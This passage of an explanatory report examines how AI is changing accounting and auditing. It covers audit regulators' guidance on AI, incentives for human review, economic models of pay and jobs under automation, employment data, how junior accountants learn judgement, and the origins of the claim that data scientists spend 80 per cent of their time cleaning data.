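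The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has no standard written specifically for AI. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, says the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants, notes that these amendments explicitly do not cover AI and that firms have no safe harbour (a set of steps that would protect them if something went wrong). Firms assume that the older standards allow AI if they validate it properly. A new PCAOB standard on firms' own quality control, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*).

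The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, has chosen principles over technology-specific rules. In August 2026 it proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable enough to serve as evidence (IAASB, 2026). Comments are due by 15 December 2026. In the US, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) published a practice aid in October on companies' and auditors' use of AI. The institute warns that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

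The FRC's guidance is the most specific about what the person has to do. It leaves the amount of review to professional judgement, and its two worked examples require different amounts. In one, AI summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor look for risks. The imagined firm doubts that current models are consistent enough for the auditor to rely on the summary alone, so the auditor must still read the minutes, and the AI helps direct the auditor's attention but saves little reading.

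In the other example, AI reads all of a company's sales contracts and extracts signs of risk, such as refund terms. A formula scores each contract, and the auditor tests those that score above a threshold. The auditor also checks that the overall result fits what the team knows about the company and answers any questions the AI passes on, but nobody has to review each classification. The firm relies on having tested the tool on many kinds of contract before release. The FRC also accepts that a tool with a higher risk of faulty output can be the better choice if it makes the audit as a whole less risky.

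### Does a signature keep a person in the work?

Some argue that AI cannot remove the human from accounting because somebody must answer for the accounts. Others argue that the human's part can be reduced to clicking "approve". Ramp's consultant described customers who have grown comfortable with the software's recommendations and now approve them with "Yep, these are good to go", instead of going line by line. The consultant meant this as praise, and the description doesn't show how many errors got through, but it does show how a vendor expects review to change.

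In Lijo's model, liability affects how long reviewers spend checking by changing how much they expect to lose from a missed error. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong and a missed error would lose the reviewer 600 minutes, a review of about 9 minutes is justified. If the loss is 6,000 minutes, about 20 minutes is justified. But a reviewer who expects to lose only 60 minutes, because the client or the employer will bear the rest, does best not to check. A partner who could lose a licence has a strong reason to read drafts, while a clerk who approves 300 invoices a day may have very little reason to check them.

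The rules support the first view only in part. They require a responsible person but don't require that person to look at every item, and the FRC's contract example shows a regulator accepting that nobody checks every item. Audit partners have long signed off audits after doing about 5 per cent of the hours, relying on staff who had read the documents. If AI does most of that reading, partners will have fewer people to ask about what the documents contain.

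Human review was also a weak point before AI arrived. In 2026 the US Federal Housing Finance Agency told the PCAOB of "persistent evidence of audit challenges" in several areas, including management review of controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. Legal responsibility probably keeps reviewers careful with large estimates and unusual items, where one mistake could end a career, but does much less for routine entries. This is particularly true in private companies such as the wholesaler, where no audit regulator inspects how the controller approves those entries.

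## What happens to pay and jobs when the routine tasks go?

When a clerk who used to type in invoices starts approving the software's entries instead, the employer might pay more for the job, pay less, or have one clerk approve what three used to type. Any of these can happen because automating part of a job removes some of the work, makes the rest cheaper to buy, and changes how much expertise the job requires.

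### Displacement and demand

Economists call the loss of work to automation "displacement". Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter apply the idea to accounting, with examples such as keeping track of what customers owe and consolidation, which means combining the accounts of several companies in a group. Software that does these tasks lowers accountants' pay and the demand for them. But accountants can also gain from technology, for instance by moving from verifying accounts into advisory work.

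Lower prices can also attract more customers. Suppose AI lets a bookkeeping firm's staff do 1.60 times as much work in an hour, the same gain as for a planning analyst whose data work becomes five times as fast. If the firm passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by 37.5 per cent. The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price changes. With a constant elasticity of ε, clients buy 1.60^ε times as much work, and the firm needs 1.60^(ε − 1) times as many staff.

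| Elasticity of demand | Work that clients buy | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 times as much | 0.79 times as many |
| 1 | 1.60 times as much | The same number |
| 1.5 | 2.02 times as much | 1.26 times as many |

The firm sheds jobs if the elasticity is below 1 and adds them if it is above 1. It isn't obvious which case applies to bookkeeping. The kitchen equipment wholesaler needs only one ledger, but it might want weekly figures, and a café owner who keeps the books at home might start paying someone to do them.

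Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied AI and machine learning in the United States between 2010 and 2023. They found that demand for workers falls as the average exposure of their tasks to AI rises. However, they point out that workers may get better at the tasks AI doesn't do, and that a company that becomes more productive with AI may hire more people overall.

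### Two clerks with the same exposure

Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that pay depends largely on whether the remaining work is harder or easier than before, which displacement and demand do not show. By expertise, they mean the specialised capability that a task requires. It earns a premium because it keeps unqualified workers out.

Computers took over many routine tasks from accounting clerks, such as recording transactions, and from stock and inventory clerks, such as compiling inventories. An exposure score would therefore predict similar effects on both jobs. But the accounting clerks still had problems to solve that required specialised knowledge, while the inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

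The wholesaler employs one of each. The table shows invented expertise ratings out of 10 for their tasks. In this example, software takes over the first two tasks in each job.

| Accounts clerk | Rating | Stock clerk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting invoices | 3 | Working out prices | 5 |
| Matching bank lines | 4 | Compiling the inventory | 4 |
| Tracing unexplained differences | 7 | Counting stock | 2 |
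| Settling disputed invoices | 8 | Loading shelves | 1 |
| Average before | 5.5 | Average before | 3 |
| Average after | 7.5 | Average after | 1.5 |

Matching bank lines and compiling the inventory have the same rating, but matching is among the accounts clerk's easier tasks and compiling is among the stock clerk's harder ones. Removing these tasks therefore raises the average rating of the accounts clerk's remaining work and lowers the stock clerk's.

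The argument assumes what Autor and Thompson call task bundling, which means that each worker must be able to do every task in the occupation that a machine doesn't do. If employers could freely split jobs, they would give the disputed invoices to an expert and the posting to someone paid less, and automating the posting would not change the expert's job. Autor and Thompson think splitting is often impractical. For example, professionals file their own travel expense claims because only they know what each receipt was for.

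Bundling fits the work of a bookkeeper who runs a small company's ledger alone, but it fits a large audit less well, because firms already give the testing to juniors and the review to managers. When AI does the testing in a large audit, the firm may need fewer juniors, which is closer to plain displacement.

### The formal model

Autor and Thompson rank workers and expert tasks on a single scale from 0 to 1. A worker can do any task at or below their own level and none above it. Each occupation is identified by its hardest task, φ. It contains all the tasks from 0 up to φ, plus a quantity θ(1 − φ) of generic tasks that anybody can do, such as greeting customers. Machines can do every expert task up to a level I, and no generic ones. The machines' share of an occupation's tasks is therefore

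min(φ, I) ÷ (φ + θ(1 − φ)).

Suppose θ is 2 and automation advances from I = 0.40 to I = 0.50.

| | Hardest task 0.80 | Hardest task 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' share before | 33% | 26% |
| Machines' share after | 42% | 29% |
| Expertise needed to enter before | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Expertise needed to enter after | 0.80 | None |

The 0.80 occupation loses more of its tasks to machines, but its workers are better off because the machines make them more productive and no new workers can do their hardest tasks. In the 0.45 occupation, a change of three percentage points removes the last task that kept other people out. New workers enter, and pay falls to the level of jobs anyone can do.

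The entry requirement for the 0.80 occupation does not rise in this example, because workers already had to be able to do its hardest task. In the model, automating the easy part of a job reduces its employment only relative to occupations that have just opened up. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks instead of the maximum, a substitution they acknowledge in a footnote. The average may be closer to how offices work. A company could once employ someone who was quick at posting and passed disputes to a colleague, but automation leaves that person with little to do.

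### Measuring expertise by how rare the words are

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson needed to measure how much expertise thousands of tasks require without relying on anyone's opinion of each one, so they used the vocabulary of official task descriptions. People save time by using specialised words when they expect the listener to know them. An economist will say "elasticity" to another economist at a conference, but will use ordinary words with a stranger on a plane. A task description that needs specialised words therefore probably describes specialised work.

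The scores come from a guide to word frequency in 60,000 samples of educational texts. Each word has an index of

10 × (log₁₀ U + 4),

where U is its frequency per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" has an index of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about 1,100 times rarer. The adjustment for spread matters because a rare word isn't always a technical one. "Pernicious" is rare, but it appears in law, medicine and fiction alike. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so that a higher score means more expertise, and average it over the words in a task and then over the tasks in an occupation.

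The resulting scores match pay reasonably well. An occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018. After allowing for the share of workers with degrees, the differences were 15 and 19 per cent. Financial managers, the group that includes controllers, scored 1.14 standard deviations above the average occupation, and bank tellers scored 0.66 below it. But dental assistants scored higher than computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much.

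Autor and Thompson recognise that the method underrates specialised work that people describe in plain words, such as a physicist devising procedures for testing materials. They use a list of words that schoolchildren know to partly correct for archaic words like "mop", which are rare but not expert. In accounting, the method could rate a routine ledger task above one of the hardest judgements in an audit, because "reconcile" and "accrual" are technical terms while "decide whether there is enough evidence" contains no technical words.

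### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then traced how each occupation's tasks had changed by comparing task descriptions in the US Labor Department's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in its successor, O*NET, from 2018. Because the two sources word the same task differently, the researchers used a language-processing method that turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. They set a cut-off for how similar two descriptions had to be to match, and used it to sort tasks into those removed, kept or added. They then linked these changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

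Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and rose in those that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction, shrinking in occupations that came to require more expertise and growing in those that came to require less. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, though their pay did not fall.

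These patterns alone don't show that automation caused the changes. For a stronger test, the researchers calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its 1977 routine tasks had disappeared. This prediction uses only information from the start of the period, so later changes in pay can't have influenced it. The prediction matched the actual changes in expertise, pay and employment. Something else that affected the same occupations, such as moving work abroad, could still explain part of the match.

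The two kinds of clerk fit the theory well. Pay in the table is a typical hourly wage after adjusting for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

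Autor and Thompson consider another explanation for the bookkeepers' decline plausible. Software may have made each clerk so productive that fewer clerks could do all the bookkeeping customers wanted. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1.

Weak demand would normally hold pay down, so saturation does not explain the 39 per cent rise by itself, but a change in who holds the jobs might. If an office has six clerks on $12 an hour and four on $18, the average is $14.40. Letting three of the lower-paid clerks go raises the average to $15.43 without anybody getting a raise. Some of the bookkeepers' gain may have happened this way, though this is hard to separate from Autor and Thompson's explanation, in which the less qualified also leave. The stock clerks' pay is easier to interpret. Online shopping probably increased demand for them, which alone would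 have raised their pay, but their pay fell.

### Would accountants follow the bookkeepers?

None of these four rows describes professional accountants. Whether their pay would rise depends on which of their tasks AI takes over. In the simplest case, AI matches and codes transactions and leaves the accruals, disputes and exceptions to people, so the remaining job would require more expertise.

But AI does not start with the easiest task and work up, as automation does in Autor and Thompson's worked model. Their general framework allows any order, which seems to fit AI better. In the 2026 month-end close test, the best model explained changes in the figures about as well as it posted bills. If AI comes to draft the accruals and the explanations, and the wholesaler's accountant mostly scans delivery notes, phones suppliers and presses "approve", the job will look more like the stock clerk's.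 More people could do it, which would put downward pressure on pay.

Licensing would slow this down for some accountants. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, anyone who files a report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must be a licensed CPA. That rule keeps unlicensed people out of the work even if its tasks become easier. It doesn't protect the wholesaler's accountant, because a private company can let anyone keep its ledger.

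### Companies that hired AI specialists

The most direct evidence on accountants' jobs comes from a study by Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore, Stephen Glaeser and Jens Böke, summarised in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession*. They used more than 76 million job postings to track about 6,800 public companies from 2014 to 2023. They measured a company's investment in accounting AI by how often it advertised for people who combine AI skills with accounting work.

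Hiring one such specialist was associated with about five fewer postings that required accounting skills, and about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditors and tax specialists. Companies that used more AI in accounting filed their annual reports about five days sooner and forecast their taxes more accurately. Their audits cost roughly $425,000 less at a typical firm. The researchers found no meaningful change in profitability, tax rates or restatements (corrections to accounts already published).

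These associations don't show that one AI specialist replaces five accountants. A company that moves its finance staff into one central office and installs a new ledger system may hire an AI specialist, advertise for fewer accountants and file sooner, all because of the reorganisation. Growth probably doesn't explain the pattern, since a growing company tends to hire more of both. Postings can also fall without a fall in employment, because a company advertises less often when fewer accountants resign.

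The result on restatements is reassuring but weak, because restatements are rare and often come years after the error. Problems caused by AI that a company adopted in 2022 might not have surfaced by the end of 2023.

The study also mostly covers older technology, such as machine learning that flags unusual transactions, and its data end about a year after ChatGPT's release. The AI was therefore much weaker than the agents that now complete audit working papers. It was also uncommon, with AI roles making up fewer than 3 per cent of postings in each area of accounting. Gallemore expects larger effects and says a company that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants may need only two "to oversee the process", but this forecast goes well beyond what the postings show.

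### Jobs, pay and official projections

US employers still have about as many bookkeeping clerks as accountants. The job figures and projections come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with the clerks' taken from the August 2026 edition and the accountants' from the edition a year earlier. The accountants' 2025 pay comes from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*.

| | Bookkeeping clerks | Accountants and auditors |
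|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,532,400 (2025) | 1,579,800 (2024) |
| Median pay, 2024 | $49,210 | $81,680 |
| Median pay, 2025 | $50,670 | $83,680 |
| Change in pay | +3.0% | +2.4% |
| Projected change in jobs | −85,600 by 2035 (−6%) | +72,800 by 2034 (+5%) |

The Bureau counts 1.53 million clerks' jobs, while Autor and Thompson's figure of 1.11 million comes from census surveys of people. One person can hold two jobs, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the number of clerks has recovered since 2018.

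Median pay across all US occupations also rose by 3.0 per cent, before inflation, so clerks kept up and accountants fell slightly behind. If automation were already making accountants' remaining work scarcer and more valuable, one would expect their pay to rise faster than clerks' pay, but a single year of data can't show whether this is happening.

The projected decline for clerks could happen almost entirely through people leaving. Each year, the Bureau expects about 144,100 openings as people retire or change occupation, and an average net loss of about 8,600 jobs. Employers could bring about that decline by leaving roughly one vacancy in eighteen unfilled.

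The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) bases these numbers on the assumption that technology and productivity will advance at about their historical pace, which now looks doubtful. The Bureau says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology moves much faster. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it adjusts for AI only where it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. But the length of task that leading models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024, as Frank and colleagues note. The projected decline in clerks' jobs is credible because it continues a trend that began decades ago, but the 6 per cent could easily be too small. The projected growth in accountants' jobs is less secure, because it relies on automation not reducing overall demand for them.

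### Did AI weaken the exposed jobs?

Many people say the damage began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. WICPA's *AI tools reshaping accounting careers* (2026), from Wisconsin's professional body for accountants, cites a Stanford University study that found a 13 per cent fall in early-career jobs in AI-exposed fields since 2022. Related research covered in Financial Accountant's *How AI may create a new accounting generation gap* (2025) suggests that jobs may fall for young workers and rise for experienced ones, because AI can replace what people learn from books but complements what they learn from practice. This resembles Autor and Thompson's account of the bookkeepers, except that juniors gain experience by doing the tasks AI removes.

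Wider employment data are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026). Customer service representatives alone lost about 130,000 jobs. But some of the steepest falls since May 2022 were in occupations that were also under pressure for other reasons. The Daily Herald lists credit clerks, down 26 per cent, and radio announcers and disc jockeys, down 21 per cent. Formulas had been replacing credit clerks' judgement for decades, and radio was losing listeners long before chatbots were widely available.

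The economist Gad Levanon found in the same federal data that clerical and sales jobs fell sharply in 2025, while much professional and managerial work grew faster. Yet exposure indices rate much professional work as no less exposed to AI than clerical and sales work, and one of the two indices Levanon tested correlated positively with job growth (0.28). The expertise theory would predict roughly this split between clerks and professionals if AI mostly removed the easier tasks of professionals, but a slowdown that hit support staff first would produce the same pattern.

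Frank and colleagues make the strongest case that something other than AI was responsible. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each state and major occupational group. Workers in exposed occupations had long faced a much lower risk than others. That advantage began shrinking in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and their risk levelled off after its release. Business and financial operations (which includes accountants) and office support (which includes clerks) both followed this pattern.

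The timing matches the rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, a rate of 5 per cent accounted for most of the lost advantage, and the period after ChatGPT added almost nothing to the explanation. When they left interest rates out, AI appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT. A study that compares exposed jobs before and after November 2022 without allowing for interest rates could therefore mistake the effect of higher rates for an effect of AI.

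New graduates rarely qualify for unemployment benefits, so the researchers also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. This weakens the case that chatbots caused the Stanford result, though they could have made matters worse later.

The argument about timing is weaker for accounting than for the economy as a whole. Frank and colleagues say they know of no earlier AI that could have affected so many exposed occupations at once. That may be true of the whole group, but De la Parra and colleagues found that companies cut back on accounting job postings as they invested in older AI, and that this investment accelerated from 2018. A decline in accounting jobs that began before ChatGPT could therefore still be partly due to AI. Data on broad occupational groups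 don't resolve this, because the group that includes accountants also includes many other occupations. Interest rates and AI use also rose over much of the same period, so it is difficult for any statistical model to separate their effects.

Frank and colleagues cite several other studies that found little effect. In Denmark, chatbot use became nearly universal in workplaces that encouraged it, with no measurable change in earnings. A US survey found small positive effects on wages and no fall in employment in exposed occupations. The evidence up to 2025 suggests that AI had at most a modest effect on accountants' jobs, though the effect on the youngest is less certain. It offers little information about 2026, when agents began to complete whole working papers.

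Employers may also be slow to act on what the technology can do. In a randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. After seeing evidence, they raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of job and more spending on training.

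## How will new accountants learn judgement?

Companies that want staff to supervise AI need people who can tell when an entry is wrong. Accountants have usually learned this in junior jobs, by doing much of the work that AI now does. The worry that AI will cut off the supply of such people has four premises:

1. Juniors learn what normal records look like by checking hundreds of them.
2. This familiarity lets them notice an abnormal record.
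3. Firms can afford to train juniors because clients pay for the routine work they do meanwhile.
4. If AI does the routine work, juniors lose the practice and firms lose the reason to hire them.

Suppose an audit trainee tests the kitchen equipment wholesaler's freight invoices. After a few hundred, the trainee knows that they come with a delivery note and aren't for round amounts, so an invoice for exactly 5,000 with no delivery note looks strange. If an agent tests the invoices instead, the trainee may see only the few it flags and never learn what ordinary ones look like.

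### Does routine checking teach judgement?

The Brookings essay *Borrowed expertise* argues that professionals develop intuition by working through cases unaided, getting some wrong and being corrected. This makes correction as important as repetition, and audit research mostly supports that view. *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* (Bonner and Lewis, 1990) reports that experienced auditors did better on average, but that specific knowledge and innate ability explained differences in performance better than experience did. *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* (Bonner, Libby and Nelson, 1997) argues that auditors need to know the categories of error before they can learn how often each occurs. For example, a trainee who finds a March invoice booked in April learns more from it if they have already been taught about timing errors.

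Routine testing also gives trainees plenty of practice at recognising normal invoices but little at investigating bad ones. If 0.5 per cent of invoices are wrong, a trainee who tests 59 a week for 40 weeks will see 2,360 invoices and about 12 errors.

Some people doubt that junior work was ever good training. Slaw's *The hidden economics of the vanishing apprenticeship* (2026), about young lawyers, describes patchy supervision and very uneven feedback. It still counts the disappearance of repeated practice as a loss, because that practice let a junior "be wrong in private, a few hundred times". In a Dutch thesis on auditors, *Judge/fail/learn* (2017), only a third of 252 auditors gave a substantiated assessment on a representative task. Those who did well said they had learned from critical situations earlier in their careers. They may overstate what those situations taught them, and others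 may have learned nothing from similar ones. Even so, the task result suggests that ordinary experience leaves many auditors unable to justify a judgement.

### When the software did the work

The closest real case is in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), which studied an accounting firm that bought fixed-asset management software in 2008. The software calculated depreciation under both accounting and tax rules and produced finished tax reports. It rarely made mistakes, so the accountants stopped checking it. One told the researchers, "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself."

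In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general system that lacked these functions. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because the old software had done it automatically and some accountants hadn't known it was necessary. The one accountant responsible for keeping the firm's knowledge up to date had left soon after the managers' decision. Consultants from the old software's supplier had to help correct the reports.

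One accountant with 15 years at the firm had lost confidence in a task she used to do. Two others had joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the harder cases, as the apprenticeship argument predicts for juniors. The firm then made training compulsory and had staff work through example cases, and their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

This evidence comes from one firm and is mainly what people remembered in interviews. The accountants were legally responsible for reports they could no longer check, and would have been just as helpless if the software had gone wrong instead of being removed. That was a problem even if, as someone could argue, the mistake was removing good software.

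Studies of auditors support this. *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008) compared auditors at three large international firms. When working without their software, auditors whose usual systems gave little guidance listed more of the relevant business risks in a familiar industry than those whose systems gave more. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar comparison of two firms. Auditors from both firms did equally well on simple tasks, but those from the firm with more formal procedures did worse on complex ones.

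Firms differ in whom they hire as well as in their software, so these comparisons can't show that the software caused the gap. Arnold and colleagues also cite an experiment in which novices with a knowledge system did better than others while they had it and worse after it was taken away. Novices may not notice the problem. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) describe a case study in which new auditors felt they knew far more with their firm's system than they would have without it.

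### Who pays for the training?

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay to teach skills that its rivals can use, because they can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, explains that juniors in professional firms earn revenue while they learn, so the firm recovers its costs before they leave. A law firm can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, and an audit firm similarly charges for its trainees' testing.

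In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model what happens to training when AI does the basic work. In their model, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained accountant produces C a year, the interest rate is r, and the trainee earns only living costs, which the example ignores, until training ends after T years. A trainee who can already produce k could leave and earn k a year elsewhere. Finishing the training is worth as much as leaving at time t only if

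k = C × e^(−r(T − t)).

A firm that taught any faster would lose the trainee, so it lets the trainee's output grow at the rate r. The firm keeps that output, which is worth today

C × T × e^(−rT).

This is largest when T = 1/r. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years, and the trainee starts at C/e, or 37 per cent of full output.

Suppose the firm gains nothing from a trainee who produces less than AI does alone. If AI alone produces more than 37 per cent of C, training has to start at a higher level, so the firm has less knowledge to sell and fewer years in which to be paid for it.

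| Trained accountant's yearly output | AI's output alone | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's profit, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 | 368 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 100 | 95 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 200 | 80 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 733 |

Profit from training barely falls at first, then collapses as AI approaches the trained accountant's level. In the last row, AI has doubled what a trained accountant can produce, and training is about twice as profitable as before even though the ratio is below e. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between AI's effect on basic work and its effect on experts.

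Training can also benefit firms in ways this model leaves out. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) train thousands of UK graduates a year knowing that many will leave, according to *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). Some who leave rise to senior positions at companies that become clients. AI doesn't remove that benefit, though a firm might get it from a smaller intake.

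*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automation can damage training even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In Ide's model, each novice works for one expert and learns that expert's skill. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so they can offer only their work in exchange for training. When machines take over more of the routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices work for weaker experts, learn less, and later teach less to their own novices.

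Output therefore jumps at first and then grows more slowly. In an example Ide uses to show the mechanism, not to forecast, output starts 68 per cent higher than it would have been without the new automation. The lead shrinks to 41 per cent after one generation and 19 per cent after two, and after three generations output is slightly below the level without it.

The conclusion can reverse if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects, and therefore more novices. The conclusion also depends on what the automated tasks teach. In an extension of the model, automating tasks with no learning value doesn't harm training. Matching bank lines may be such a task, but testing freight invoices probably isn't.

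### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

In September 2025 PwC planned to cut 200 entry-level jobs in the UK (Mousicos, 2025, *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*). PwC's US chief executive said in August 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Ward-Brennan refers to reports of smaller graduate intakes across the Big Four. But Harris-Davison (2026, *PwC chief*) reported in October that the head of PwC UK expects hiring of young people in professional services to "push back up".

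AI is only one possible cause of smaller graduate intakes. Ward-Brennan also mentions a gloomier economy and graduates taking longer to move on after training. Slower departures alone could shrink intakes a good deal. A firm that wants 3,000 juniors has to recruit 1,000 a year if a third of them leave annually, but only 750 if a quarter leave.

The Big Four may also have hired too many people earlier. Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* that the pandemic gave the firms false hope of double-digit growth. *Revealed* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that KPMG and Deloitte have offered redundancy terms above the legal minimum, so the cuts also affect existing staff.

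Offshoring and a shortage of accounting graduates could also reduce intakes. Offshoring would move the junior work to another country, where trainees could still learn from it. A shortage would leave vacancies unfilled and push up starting pay, whereas AI should reduce the number of vacancies. Announcements of smaller intakes don't show which of these is the cause.

Economy-wide data give some support to the AI explanation. Ide cites one study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, and another that found a 16 per cent relative fall in early-career employment in highly exposed occupations. Senior employment was unaffected in both, which a general slump would not easily explain. A third study found fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed white-collar occupations. However, Johnston and Makridis found gains in jobs and pay for younger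 workers, and Frank and colleagues' evidence on timing points to interest rates. None of these figures is specific to accounting. Ide also notes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go, although there are anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

### Other ways to learn

Simulated cases are the most obvious substitute for routine work. Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* recommends them in place of learning "by osmosis". A simulation can include twenty errors in a hundred invoices, so a trainee sees more errors in a day than in a year of testing. The trainee might then expect errors to be common, so a course would also need to teach how rare they are.

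Arnold and colleagues had 67 novice accountants work through six simulated client engagements in three days using a decision-support system. Some used screens organised the way experts organise the subject, while others used a generic layout. Some saw explanations automatically, and the rest had to ask for them. Expert-style screens and automatic explanations each brought the novices' understanding of how ideas in the field relate closer to that of experts. Everyone did the simulations, so the experiment can't show whether simulation trains accountants better than ordinary junior work. It also didn't measure whether the novices later caught more errors.

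Trials of AI tutoring have used students rather than accountants. The Slow Panic's *The apprenticeship cliff* describes an experiment in which two AI systems improved students' performance during practice. Once the systems were removed, students who had used a general assistant scored 17 per cent below the control group, while those who had used a tutor with safeguards showed no such deficit. An accounting trainee would presumably learn more from a system that makes them choose the account for an invoice than from one that fills in the answer.

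Reviewing AI output is already becoming a junior's job. The American Accounting Association summarises interviews with 27 auditors in Canada, who said staff had moved from data entry to interpreting results and analysing exceptions. That gives juniors harder cases earlier, but the study also found that less time in person with clients and senior colleagues limits what they learn on the job. Junior accountants in Choi and Xie's study sometimes accepted suggestions that the software had marked as doubtful, so review may not teach much unless someone checks the reviewer's decisions. A firm could have trainees record their own answer before they see the AI's, then discuss the differences. This would take time that the firm can't bill. Brookings also points out that a memo written with a lot of AI help looks the same as one written without it.

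Rayo and Ide also propose ways to pay for training, including lower pay for a period after training ends, public subsidies for junior posts, and taxes on some uses of entry-level automation. The lower pay would be hard to enforce because trainees could leave.

Licensing rules are also changing, mainly to attract more candidates. Several US states, beginning with Ohio in 2025, now let CPA candidates with a bachelor's degree replace the usual extra year of study with a second year of work experience. The change puts more weight on learning at work, so it will produce better accountants only if firms still offer junior jobs and those jobs involve more than approving the software's output.

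## Is the split similar in law, medicine, data science and software?

Accountants say that records take up much of their week. Data scientists, doctors, lawyers and programmers make similar complaints, but the evidence differs by profession. Data scientists have answered surveys much like those for planning teams, and hospital software logs the minutes that doctors spend on notes. The studies of lawyers and programmers mostly time single tasks or count finished pieces of work, so they don't give a share of the week to compare with the planning teams' 47 per cent.

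### Where the 80 per cent for data cleaning came from

Data scientists analyse an organisation's records and build statistical models from them. The best-known claim about them is that they spend 80 per cent of their time cleaning data and 20 per cent analysing it. It was already a saying by 2014, when Wickham's *Tidy Data* introduced it with "It is often said" and cited a 2003 work by Dasu and Johnson.

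Other estimates appeared that year, none based on logged hours. IT Business Edge's *The Real Life of a Data Scientist* (2014) put the share at 60 to 80 per cent in its introduction to a slideshow from Trifacta, which sold data-preparation software. In August the New York Times gave 50 to 80 per cent, based on interviews and expert estimates. A day later, the Revolutions blog post *Data Cleaning is a critical part of the Data Science process* reported this as simply 80 per cent.

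Many later articles rely on a survey by CrowdFlower, which sold a service for preparing data. In its *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016), 60 per cent of respondents said they spent the most time cleaning and organising data, and 19 per cent said collecting it. These are shares of people, not of time. If ten data scientists each spent 30 per cent of the week cleaning data and less than that on any other task, all ten would name cleaning.

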